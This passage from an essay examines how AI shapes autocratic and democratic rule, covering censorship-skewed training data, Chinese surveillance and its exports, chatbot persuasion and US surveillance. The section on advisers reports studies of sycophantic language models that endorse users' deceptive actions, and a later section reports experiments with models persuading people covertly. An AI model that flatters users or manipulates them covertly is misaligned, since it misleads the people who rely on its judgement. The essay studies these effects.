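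Farrell and his co-authors argue that machine learning will make this worse. Engineers adjust such a system until its outputs score well on a measure they have chosen. In an autocracy, the leader's ideology affects which measure they choose, what data they collect and how officials read the results. Suppose the police use past arrests to train a system that identifies likely dissidents. It will pick out people who resemble those the police arrested before. The police will arrest some of them too, and those arrests will go into next year's training data. The system's results will then look like statistical evidence for the ruler's original suspicion.

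The same loop can form in a democracy. Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* describes how Kristian Lum and William Isaac gave a predictive policing program the 2010 drug arrests from Oakland, California. The program recommended policing a mostly Black, working-class area, although survey data showed drug use all over the city. When the researchers simulated the arrests that would follow, it recommended the same area more strongly. They could expose the error because they had an independent survey and were free to publish. In an autocracy, people with such evidence may be unable to publish it.

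The Chinese cases support only part of the argument. Officials corrupted the numbers that rulers depend on, but neither the growth targets nor the Wuhan cover-up required machine learning. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and pointed to research by the political scientist Eddie Yang as a proper test of them.

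### Why frightened citizens are hard to read

The more people fear a ruler, the less truthful the information the ruler receives. This problem is much older than AI, and the economist Ronald Wintrobe called it the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). A ruler who can punish anyone has trouble telling loyal subjects from frightened ones.

Another economist, Timur Kuran, calls it preference falsification when people profess views in public that they do not hold in private. It can spread, because each person who feigns approval makes dissent look rarer and riskier to everyone else. People also conceal their views by staying silent. In a survey for *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4 percent of 523 users of Chinese social media said they censored themselves to some degree.

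Suppose every supporter of a ruler says so in public, and a fraction f of opponents pretend to be supporters. If true support is s, then reported support is s + f(1 − s). A model that learns public opinion only from what people post will estimate reported support. Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how that estimate could drift over three years.

| Year | True support | Opponents who feign approval | Model's estimate of support |
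|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 45% | 60% | 78% |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 88% |

The ruler takes the estimate of 70 percent support as a mandate and continues an unpopular policy, so true support falls. Officials also use the model to find the remaining critics, which frightens more people into pretending to be supporters. By the third year, the estimate is 48 points too high. Analyzing ten times as many posts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

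A ruler who knew f could correct for it. With reported support of 88 percent and f at 0.8, the formula gives the true figure of 40 percent. But nobody observes f directly, and a ruler who guesses 0.7 will conclude that support is 60 percent. Fear can also fade quickly. If a large protest lowers f to 0.2, reported support drops from 88 to 52 percent even though nobody has changed their mind.

### What censorship does to training data

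Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared two Chinese-language encyclopedias whose text developers use to train language software. Baidu Baike, run by a Chinese company, reviews every edit before publication. Chinese-language Wikipedia does not, and China has blocked it since 2015. Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. They measured whether political terms were closer to words like "stability" or "chaos".

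Terms for democracy and collective action were closer to the negative words in the Baidu version, while terms for the Communist Party were closer to the positive ones. The effect sizes were 0.50, 0.66 and 1.05, on a scale where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. The names of prominent dissidents did not follow the pattern consistently, probably because Baidu Baike contains so little about them that the names had few associations.

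Yang and Roberts tested whether this affects a practical task by training classifiers to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative. They used the same hand-labelled headlines each time and changed only the embeddings. Their best type of classifier was right 82.8 percent of the time with the Baidu embeddings and 81.6 percent with the Wikipedia ones. An official who checked only overall accuracy would have found nothing wrong. But the classifiers using the Baidu embeddings tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and protest more negatively. In one headline, Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy. Human readers had marked it as positive, but one of these classifiers marked it as negative. These shifts were fairly small in the best classifier, and Yang and Roberts acknowledge that the two encyclopedias differ in more ways than censorship.

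Yang then tested a censor's AI more directly. According to Farrell, Yang obtained 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and the model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity. Pluralistic adds that the posts came from the start of the pandemic, before platforms had to censor much of the discussion of it, so Yang could treat them as fairly candid speech. Yang could then use the company's model to identify which posts cautious users would have kept to themselves, simulate different levels of self-censorship, and see how well an AI trained on the resulting data performed.

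*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (Yang) reports that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises. In a crisis, people start to write things they had previously held back, so the training data contain few examples of them. Adding more posts from the same censored source barely helped, while adding Chinese speakers' Twitter posts helped considerably, but not enough to make up for the missing domestic speech. One reason, according to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026), is that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that may not appear on foreign platforms.

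Yang measured how well AI recognises posts that a censor would want to remove. Estimating how many people would support a blockade of Taiwan is a different task, though it suffers from the same missing data. The candid sample was also imperfect, because Chinese platforms were already blocking some phrases about the outbreak in its first weeks, according to Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto. Yang's experiment makes the mechanism credible, but there is no documented case of an AI model misleading a Chinese leader about public opinion.

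### From bad information to war

A ruler considering war also needs to know how well the army would fight and how the enemy would respond, and subordinates supply most of that information. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) presents a mathematical model of how that information becomes inaccurate.

According to Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel*, the model starts with a ruler who must decide, each time a rival's challenge fails, whether to spare the rival or repress them through arrest, exile or execution. Repression reduces the immediate threat, but a ruler who has killed or jailed opponents has more to fear from losing power, because a successor may do the same to them. The ruler therefore values subordinates' loyalty more and their competence less. Bad decisions become more likely, and better-informed people lack the power to stop them. Egorov and Sonin conclude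 that repression and bad decisions reinforce each other, even in autocracies with elaborate institutions.

Invented numbers can illustrate the choice between loyalty and competence. Suppose a capable adviser gives disastrous advice 10 percent of the time and joins a plot 5 percent of the time, while a loyal but mediocre one does so 30 percent and 1 percent of the time. If a disaster does the ruler 20 units of harm and losing power does L units, the expected harm is 2 + 0.05L with the capable adviser and 6 + 0.01L with the mediocre one. The two are equal when L is 100. A ruler who expects a quiet retirement after losing power might put L at 50 and appoint the capable adviser. One who expects prison might put it at 200 and appoint the mediocre adviser, accepting three times the risk of disaster.

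Bad advice about the army or the enemy can leave no settlement that both sides would accept, because an overconfident ruler may hold out for more than the rival will concede. Overestimating public support instead leads a ruler to underestimate the political damage from fighting.

Egorov and Sonin show that rational rulers could fall into this trap, but they don't show that Putin did. According to Kellogg Insight, Egorov thinks Putin's economic policies were relatively sound in his first term, and that the need to hold on to power later corrupted Russia's institutions from the top down. The theory doesn't depend on AI, but AI could affect the problem it describes in at least two ways. If AI made repression easier, rulers would be tempted to use more of it, which would raise the stakes of losing office. But a competent AI adviser might ease the choice between loyalty and competence, since the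 ruler would not have to fear it as a rival for power. The ruler would still have to trust the people who choose the AI's data and settings, and could easily pick them for their loyalty.

### How AI could inform rulers better

Rulers can get some useful information without relying on what frightened people are willing to say. Weber (2025) argues in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that cameras and other sensors now let China's leaders watch events without waiting for reports to pass through layers of self-interested officials. Beijing already shares such a system with neighbouring Hebei province, while information from distant Tibet still travels through the bureaucracy. China's leaders have always kept several rival security agencies so that no single one controls what they hear. Sensor data give them another way to check what those agencies report.

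The best evidence that machines can audit officials comes from technology simpler than AI. China used to rely on local governments to report air pollution, then installed monitors that sent readings automatically. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that reported levels of PM10, a common form of particle pollution, rose by 35 percent as soon as cities switched. Local officials had evidently been underreporting pollution. Some later tampered with the new equipment, including officials in Xi'an who stuffed cotton into the samplers, but the central government was still better informed than before.

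Language models could do something similar with complaints. People who report unpaid wages or a broken sewer want the government to know the truth, so their complaints are more honest than public praise. A ministry that once read a sample of complaints could use software to sort them all and compare them with what local officials claim. This could greatly improve government at home without improving decisions about war, because few people would use a complaints service to say that the leader is wrong about Taiwan.

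Rulers who can see what people are doing may also still fail to predict what they will do next. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan took up cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. Weber notes that the authorities had cameras and drones and watched the rides for weeks, but the rides' popularity still surprised them, and they abruptly shut the rides down.

Rulers also have better technology than the 2022 essay assumed. Farrell and his co-authors described systems that could not apply lessons from one task to another without engineers' help, and that often failed when they met something unexpected. A general-purpose language model can summarise police reports, foreign newspapers and petitions without separate training for each. Such models also learn from text written outside China, so they should cope better with political speech that is missing from domestic platforms,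 as Yang's result with Twitter posts suggests. They still cannot recover an opinion that nobody has expressed. If a supporter and a frightened opponent write the same praise, even a better model cannot tell them apart unless other traces of their behaviour reveal the difference.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, go further and argue that better AI could never solve the autocrat's problem. They point out that if ten people in a million are real threats, a system that is 99 percent accurate will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The arithmetic is right, but it is a weak argument against future systems, because one that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a million would raise about one false alarm in the same million people.

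Their points about human behaviour are harder to answer. Citizens change what they say and do once they learn what the state is measuring, and officials tamper with measurements that affect their careers. In 2022, local officials in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anyone in Beijing who trusted the health data would have wrongly concluded that these customers were a health risk.

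### When the adviser flatters

Even a leader with accurate data may get a flattering interpretation of it. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Part of the cause is that developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering.

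Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering responses about a personal conflict left people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again.

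Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on political opinions in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased.

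None of these participants had an intelligence service or a cabinet, so the size of the effect on a head of government is unknown. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because overconfidence closes the bargaining range. Human advisers often flatter out of fear or ambition, so their flattery is worst under personalist leaders. A chatbot may flatter any user, including a prime minister whose ministers argue freely. Aides can pass the flattery on without meaning to, for instance by asking a model to support the boss's plan and presenting the answer as analysis.

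Developers can train models to disagree, and a leader can tell staff to ask the models for the strongest case against a plan. But these remedies work only if somebody wants the disagreement. An official who is afraid to contradict the ruler in person will probably not forward a chatbot's memo that does so.

### Correction when everyone consults the same models

Models' answers can also favour a government regardless of who asks. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese training text for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 1.6 percent of all documents matched, but the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Nearly nine in ten of the matching documents came from sites other than known government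 or news domains, so removing official websites would leave most of them in the training text.

The team then trained a small open model further on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Research assistants also compared the answers that GPT-3.5, an American commercial model, gave to the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to Beijing 75 percent of the time. Newer models gave similar results. An American analyst who asks a chatbot in Chinese about China's politics may therefore receive some of Beijing's own messaging without being told where it came from.

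Democracies depend on different people catching different mistakes. Suppose a president's staff, a congressional committee and a newspaper each have a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw in the case for a war. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it less than 1 percent of the time. If all three rely on one model and adopt its error, they could all miss it as much as 20 percent of the time.

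Using models from different companies may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues, found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

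AI can also make it harder for rulers to learn what the public thinks. Contractors for telecommunications companies once sent an American regulator many fake comments against net neutrality rules, and investigators could spot them because thousands were nearly identical. Farrell and colleagues warned that a language model could write 20,000 distinct comments in the style of swing voters. If the agency then uses another model to summarise the comments, it may report a view that hardly anyone holds as public opinion.

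Citizens still learn a lot without asking a chatbot. They know whether they have lost a job, what food costs and whether a relative has come home from a war, and they can vote accordingly. This direct experience protects domestic policy better than foreign policy, where most people have little of it to set against an official account. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, many American officials, legislators and newspapers accepted the same mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, even without language models. Inspectors and journalists later exposed the error, and voters punished the president's party in 2006. If a crisis over Taiwan lasted only a few days, the few people able to contradict the president in time would have to correct any such error, and it would matter a great deal whether they had a source other than the model the president's own staff had used.

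## What AI does to governments' control over citizens

A ruler who misjudges public opinion can stay in power if the police can stop people from acting on it. Stopping them takes less knowledge than governing well, since the police need to know who is organising a march but not why everyone else has stayed at home. AI could therefore strengthen an autocrat's control while leaving the autocrat badly informed about public opinion.

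### The case that AI favours autocracy

Autocrats who wanted economic growth used to face a trade-off. A modern economy needs educated people who can travel, trade and share information, and such people can also organise against the government. SMA's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (2018) summarises a talk in which Nicholas Wright, a neurologist who studies AI and politics, argued that with AI a state could now let its citizens grow rich and still control them tightly. If software can pick out the few people likely to cause trouble, the state has less need to restrict everyone else. Wright called this system digital authoritarianism. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay quoted in Democracy Digest's *AI prompts new competition*, he expected digital authoritarianism's struggle with liberal democracy to resemble the twentieth-century contest between democracy, fascism and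 communism.

In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could erase many of democracy's practical advantages. Soviet planners failed partly because no office in Moscow could process all the information that buyers and sellers handle in a market economy. Harari thought AI might process it centrally, making it an advantage to gather all the data in one place.

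Two decades ago, the political scientist Ian Bremmer drew a J-shaped curve relating a country's stability to its openness. In this model, closed autocracies are fairly stable, countries that have partly opened are the most likely to break down under stress, and mature democracies are the most stable. In *Can democracy survive AI?*, Bremmer (2025) now suggests that AI could make closed systems more stable than open ones.

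Wright, Harari and Bremmer could each be right even if the other two are wrong. Cameras might prevent protests without making central planning efficient, and a regime that faces no protests can still fall if its leaders turn on each other. The best evidence so far is about protests.

### Police purchases and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched these with a list of 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition software and found about 28,000 purchases by the police and other public security agencies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, the economists used a database of news reports that recorded 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

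Police bought more of the software after unrest in their prefecture, the level of government below the province. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. But something else could have caused both increases. A booming city, for example, might have more labour disputes and more money for its police.

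To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used the weather to predict local unrest. A thunderstorm may keep people at home on a day when people elsewhere in China are protesting, but it is unrelated to the local police budget. An algorithm took 18 weather measurements and a record of whether unrest occurred elsewhere that day, and selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Unrest predicted by the weather also led to more purchases, with a larger estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

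Measuring the effect of the software on later protests was harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. The economists asked instead whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets did so less where the police already had more AI. Leaving out a negligible term, their main estimate is:

change in unrest = 0.92W − 0.23(W × A)

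Where the local police have already bought an average stock of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raises unrest by 0.92. Where their stock is one standard deviation above average, the same weather raises unrest by only 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half in prefectures where the police had built up both software and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools, so the reduction probably isn't just due to some prefectures being richer or better run.

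The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in two of the four versions it passes only a loose test of statistical significance. Police departments that bought a lot of AI may also have changed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Most of the events in their data were local disputes that did not threaten the regime.

They found that repression helped the firms as well. Within two years of its first police contract following unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. Some of these were for commercial customers, and the chance that the firm would start exporting tripled. The contracts brought in money and probably gave firms government data, such as street video, to train their software on. In this industry, the demand for political control seems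 to have encouraged innovation, which many economists had expected autocracy to stifle. China's technological strength, which belongs to the external route, thus grew partly out of its domestic policing.

### Surveillance exports

A second study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese firms made 250 of them and American firms 215. Relative to trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such bias. China's deals were still split almost evenly between the two groups.

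Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest raised the chance of a deal that year by 7 to 10 percentage points. Unrest had no such effect in mature democracies or on purchases from the United States.

It is less clear that the purchases kept anyone in power. The study divides 44 autocracies and weak democracies by how much Chinese surveillance AI they imported during periods of high unrest. Only 1 of the 21 heavier importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter ones. Chance could explain the difference, because if the six transitions were spread at random among the 44 countries, the heavier importers would get at most one about 11 percent of the time. Elections also deteriorated in countries that imported heavily from China during unrest, but countries that bought from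 the United States showed a similar but less certain decline. Beraja and colleagues think that rulers tightening control probably buy the technology and weaken elections at the same time.

### Language models in Chinese censorship and policing

Both studies end before language models came into wide use. *The party's AI*, an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), uses Chinese procurement documents, job advertisements and official announcements to examine what has changed since. It reports that AI now does much of the online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. More than 100 job advertisements for censors showed that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement.

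Chinese law makes companies responsible for what their users post, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship systems to smaller firms that could not build their own. Chatbot developers have to censor too. A 2025 national standard requires them to drop any source of training data if more than 5 percent of it is "illegal or undesirable", and to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.

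Many Chinese police departments announced in 2025 that they had adopted DeepSeek, a domestic language model. One in Weiyuan county, Gansu, said that its system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles' features to help decide where to send officers. Facial recognition could already identify a person in a crowd, and police now want help combining those identifications with phone records, sensor data and other departments' files. The Chinese state is also paying for models that can monitor the Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean languages, because commercial developers have little reason to serve such small markets.

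In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court told all courts to develop AI systems by 2025, but said AI would never make rulings. Ryan and colleagues found that courts are under pressure to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences as well as to draft paperwork. Defence lawyers in Shanghai cannot examine the algorithms or data behind the city's system for criminal cases. AI can hardly make convictions much more likely, because the procuratorate, the state prosecution service, reported a conviction rate of 99.7 percent for 2024, with only 418 people acquitted. AI may matter more by letting the same officials process more cases and leaving local judges less room to depart from what their superiors want.

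Nearly all of this evidence shows that Chinese agencies have adopted AI, not how well the systems work, and police departments and suppliers both have reasons to boast. Ryan and colleagues themselves say the use of generative AI in urban surveillance is at a fairly early stage.

### State media in chatbots' answers

Censorship also affects chatbots that the censoring government does not control. Waight and colleagues found that training a small model on scripted Chinese news changed its description of China from an autocratic country to a democracy. Training it instead on the same amount of ordinary Chinese web text did not change the description.

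The team also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. They asked commercial models about each country's politics in English and in the local language. In countries with less press freedom, the local-language answer was more likely to be the more favourable to the government. Other differences between the countries could explain part of this pattern, and the governments need not have intended it. State media are usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge, so developers who collect text from the web pick up a lot of official writing. Solomon Messing, a co-author, found that newer models completed memorised phrases from state media considerably more often than those in the original study.

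### How far chatbots can move voters

Democratic governments cannot dictate news coverage, but candidates, companies and foreign states can all use chatbots to persuade voters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this, three experiments in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in Britain. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who were initially opposed. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, more than a third of the effect remained.

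Tailoring the argument to the person and using a larger model both mattered less than many people had feared. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and telling it which strategy to use increased it by up to 27 percent. The most successful strategy was to fill the conversation with facts, or claims that sounded like facts. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

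*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking to an AI model changes people's support for candidates in real elections. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election, and about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles before national elections in 2025. Each person talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support by nearly four points out of 100, well above the usual effect of a video advertisement. In Canada and Poland, the shift was around ten points among voters who opposed the candidate the model argued for. About a third of the effect lasted for more than a month.

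These shifts would be much smaller across a whole electorate. Suppose one American voter in ten has such a conversation a month before an election, and a third of a four-point shift survives until polling day. Average support then moves by about 0.13 points, even if the other side does nothing. That could matter only in a very close race. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and they were paid to keep talking. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science* on both studies, describes the models as effective but "not extraordinarily" persuasive.

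People may also act on what a chatbot tells them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which models were told to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing that they were trying to persuade them. A control group chatted about neutral subjects such as recycling.

When two parties compete, the effects of their chatbots should partly cancel out. The risk to democracy is greater if one government or company controls an assistant that most people already use for other things. The results on training suggest that whoever controls the assistant could make it far more persuasive without building a larger model, and users would not have to seek out a political conversation to be affected. The First Amendment would be an obstacle to an American government that ordered a company to do this, because it protects the company's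 speech as well as the user's. President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" applied to the models that federal agencies buy, not to those the public uses.

### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

AI-made advertising appeared early in the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee released a video that used AI to show Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, speaking words he had said only in a print interview. The video carried a small label. Because the fake footage used a genuine quotation, it is hard to say whether a rule against false statements should cover it.

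Unlike a chatbot, an advertisement like this cannot answer a viewer's objections. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. Using AI to make such advertisements cheaper will not change many votes if they remain ineffective. Fabricated footage could have more effect in a primary or a local race, where voters know less about the candidates.

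In the United States, free speech law limits what governments can do about political deepfakes. About half the states had laws on them by 2025, but that August a federal judge struck down one of California's for violating the First Amendment. The amendment makes it hard to ban deceptive political ads, and also hard for an incumbent to ban criticism by calling it AI-generated.

### Surveillance by the US government

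American agencies use some of the same tools as Chinese police. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) paid the software company Palantir about $30 million for a system to help select and track people for deportation. That year, ICE officers also began using a phone app that identifies people by their faces. News reports in spring 2025 described a State Department programme that used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for Hamas.

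The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police therefore generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past locations from a phone company. But several federal agencies have bought similar location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, on the theory that anyone may buy it.

AI can make it much less expensive for a government to analyse the information it holds about its citizens. Suppose an agency has location data on a million people, and an analyst needs an hour to work out one person's habits and associates. Profiling everyone would take about 500 analysts a full year. If a model could do it for ten cents a person, the total cost would be $100,000. American law mostly regulates how the government collects information and has relied on the cost of labour to limit what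 the government does with it afterwards, so AI weakens that limit. Anthropic gave this as one reason for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance.

The remaining limits depend on people outside the agencies. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies share records but has many exceptions. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that ICE and two other agencies had broken privacy rules when they bought location data. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over their pro-Palestinian speech. Courts usually act after the harm, and they can hear a case only if someone discovers the surveillance and sues. Still, a Chinese student who lost a university place because of a police algorithm would have no comparable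 court to turn to.

### Do regimes with better surveillance last longer?

There is some evidence that digital repression helps dictatorships survive. *The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, examined 91 dictatorships between 2000 and 2017. The 37 that collapsed had used significantly less digital repression, on average, than those that survived. However, richer and better-organised regimes are able to use more of it, and might have survived anyway.

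Surveillance could also prolong a regime less than its effect on protest suggests, because it changes how the ruler treats citizens who pose no threat. An autocrat who doesn't know which citizens are dangerous has a reason to keep all of them reasonably content, for instance with better schools and clinics. Once the police can identify the dangerous ones, it may be cheaper to arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu Xu tested this idea in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), using the gradual introduction of digital police surveillance across Chinese counties. After counties adopted it, they spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods.

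If concessions shrink, protests may become rarer but more dangerous to the regime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autocracy has a 20 percent chance of a serious crisis each year, and a crisis brings it down 10 percent of the time. Its yearly risk of collapse is 2 percent. Surveillance then cuts the chance of a crisis to 10 percent, but because people have more grievances and less to lose, a crisis now brings the regime down 25 percent of the time. The yearly risk rises to 2.5 percent, and the regime's expected life falls from 50 years to 40. Anyone who judged its security by counting protests would think it had become more secure.

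Surveillance did not prevent China's largest recent protests, but it helped the government contain them. In late November 2022, people in many cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest the strict Covid-19 lockdowns. Ryan and colleagues note that the authorities later traced and visited even people who had covered their faces and had never dealt with the police. Yet the government also abandoned most of the lockdown policy within about two weeks. The protests were not the only cause, since the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering, but Beijing evidently did not think that tracking the protesters would be enough.

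In Bangladesh, Sheikh Hasina's government had spent years acquiring equipment to intercept phone calls and messages, and it shut down the internet when student protests spread in July 2024. The security forces killed hundreds of people, and the protests grew. Hasina fled on 5 August after the army was unwilling to keep firing on the crowds. Identifying protesters is of limited use when there are too many to arrest, and Hasina still needed soldiers to obey her orders.

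Autocrats are overthrown more often by insiders than by popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two thirds of them and popular uprisings about a tenth. Cameras in public squares do little to prevent a coup, but a leader could use AI to watch officials and military officers.

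China has tried using AI to monitor its own officials. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported on Zero Trust, an AI system that searched government databases for signs of corruption, such as unusual property transfers. It had caught 8,721 officials since 2012 in a trial covering 30 counties and cities, but some local governments had switched it off. The officials who would have to operate such a system are also its targets. If the central government overcame their resistance, the system could make it very hard for anyone to organise against the leader.

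Surveillance of officials matters more for the rivalry than surveillance of citizens, because surveillance of officials would push China further towards personal rule, which is associated with more international disputes. Surveillance of citizens might mainly keep the Communist Party in power when it would otherwise have fallen or had to share power. That would also be an effect on the regime, but it would be hard to observe because nothing would appear to change.

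### Ideological competition abroad

Wright expected digital authoritarianism to compete with democracy much as communism once did, but it appeals to different people. Communist parties offered workers and peasants in other countries a better life and recruited millions of them. Few citizens anywhere campaign for their own police to have more cameras, except to reduce crime. The main customers for surveillance equipment are rulers and city governments, who can buy it without adopting China's political system or taking its side. Mature democracies have also bought a good deal of it.

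Haas argued that leaders fear a rival's ideology partly because it might win followers at home. If he is right, American leaders have less to fear from Chinese surveillance methods than their predecessors thought they had to fear from communism. China's leaders probably have more reason to worry, because free elections and an uncensored press appeal to some Chinese citizens. Using AI to suppress those citizens' opinions may not remove the leaders' fear.

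Exports of surveillance AI could still affect the rivalry indirectly. If they help autocrats friendly to China survive unrest, China would lose fewer partners to revolutions, and the United States would gain fewer democratic allies. The comparison of 1 in 21 with 5 in 23 is consistent with this but too weak to establish it. China's own example may matter more. If China stays rich, orderly and under one party for decades, other rulers would have reason to think they can refuse political reform, even if they never buy Chinese surveillance technology.

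## What happens when rulers need fewer workers, soldiers and officials

Rulers can use surveillance to find out whom to arrest, but they still need people to make the arrests. They also need workers to produce tax revenue and officials to collect it. Several writers on AI argue that rulers share power in large part because they depend on these people, and that rulers may stop sharing it when machines can do the work instead.

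### Why rulers have shared power

Ben Garfinkel's *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) starts by pointing out that democracy is historically rare. States first appeared about five thousand years ago, and until the last two centuries nearly all of them were dictatorships. To explain the change, Garfinkel draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that elites accept democracy when they have little to fear from it or a lot to fear from refusing it.

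Industrialisation gave elites less to fear from democracy and gave ordinary people more leverage. Landowners had dreaded giving peasants the vote because peasants could then divide up their estates, which could not be moved abroad. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory loses much of its value if a government breaks it up, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also profited from educated workers, so they accepted taxes for schools more readily. Meanwhile, workers gathered in cities, where they could organise, and states came to rely on mass armies whose conscripts could ask for something in return.

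Garfinkel argues that full automation would undo most of this. Strikes would be pointless, armies would not need conscripts, and educating ordinary children would no longer make anyone else richer. Most people might live on welfare payments, so voters would demand more redistribution just as elites lost their reasons to grant it. Garfinkel gave about an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, but warned against taking the number too seriously. A thousand-year forecast is of little use for predicting the United States and China in the 2030s, but the effects Garfinkel describes would begin as soon as the automation arrived.

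Historical support for the theory is uneven. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the research and finds a fairly strong link between voting rights and war. Most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major wars, when governments wanted soldiers and higher taxes. The demand for educated workers probably helped extend the vote too, though schooling takes decades to pay off and any one factory owner gets little of the benefit. The evidence is weakest for the idea that armed citizens frightened rulers into democracy. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi.

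Rulers can also need people without giving them any rights. Stalin depended on tens of millions of workers and soldiers, none of whom could vote him out. And people can keep their rights after the need has passed. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, ended the draft in 1973, and has about 1.3 million on active duty today, yet Americans still elect their government. Losing one kind of dependence is evidently not enough to end a democracy. AI is more worrying because it may reduce the need for workers, soldiers and officials at the same time.

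### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

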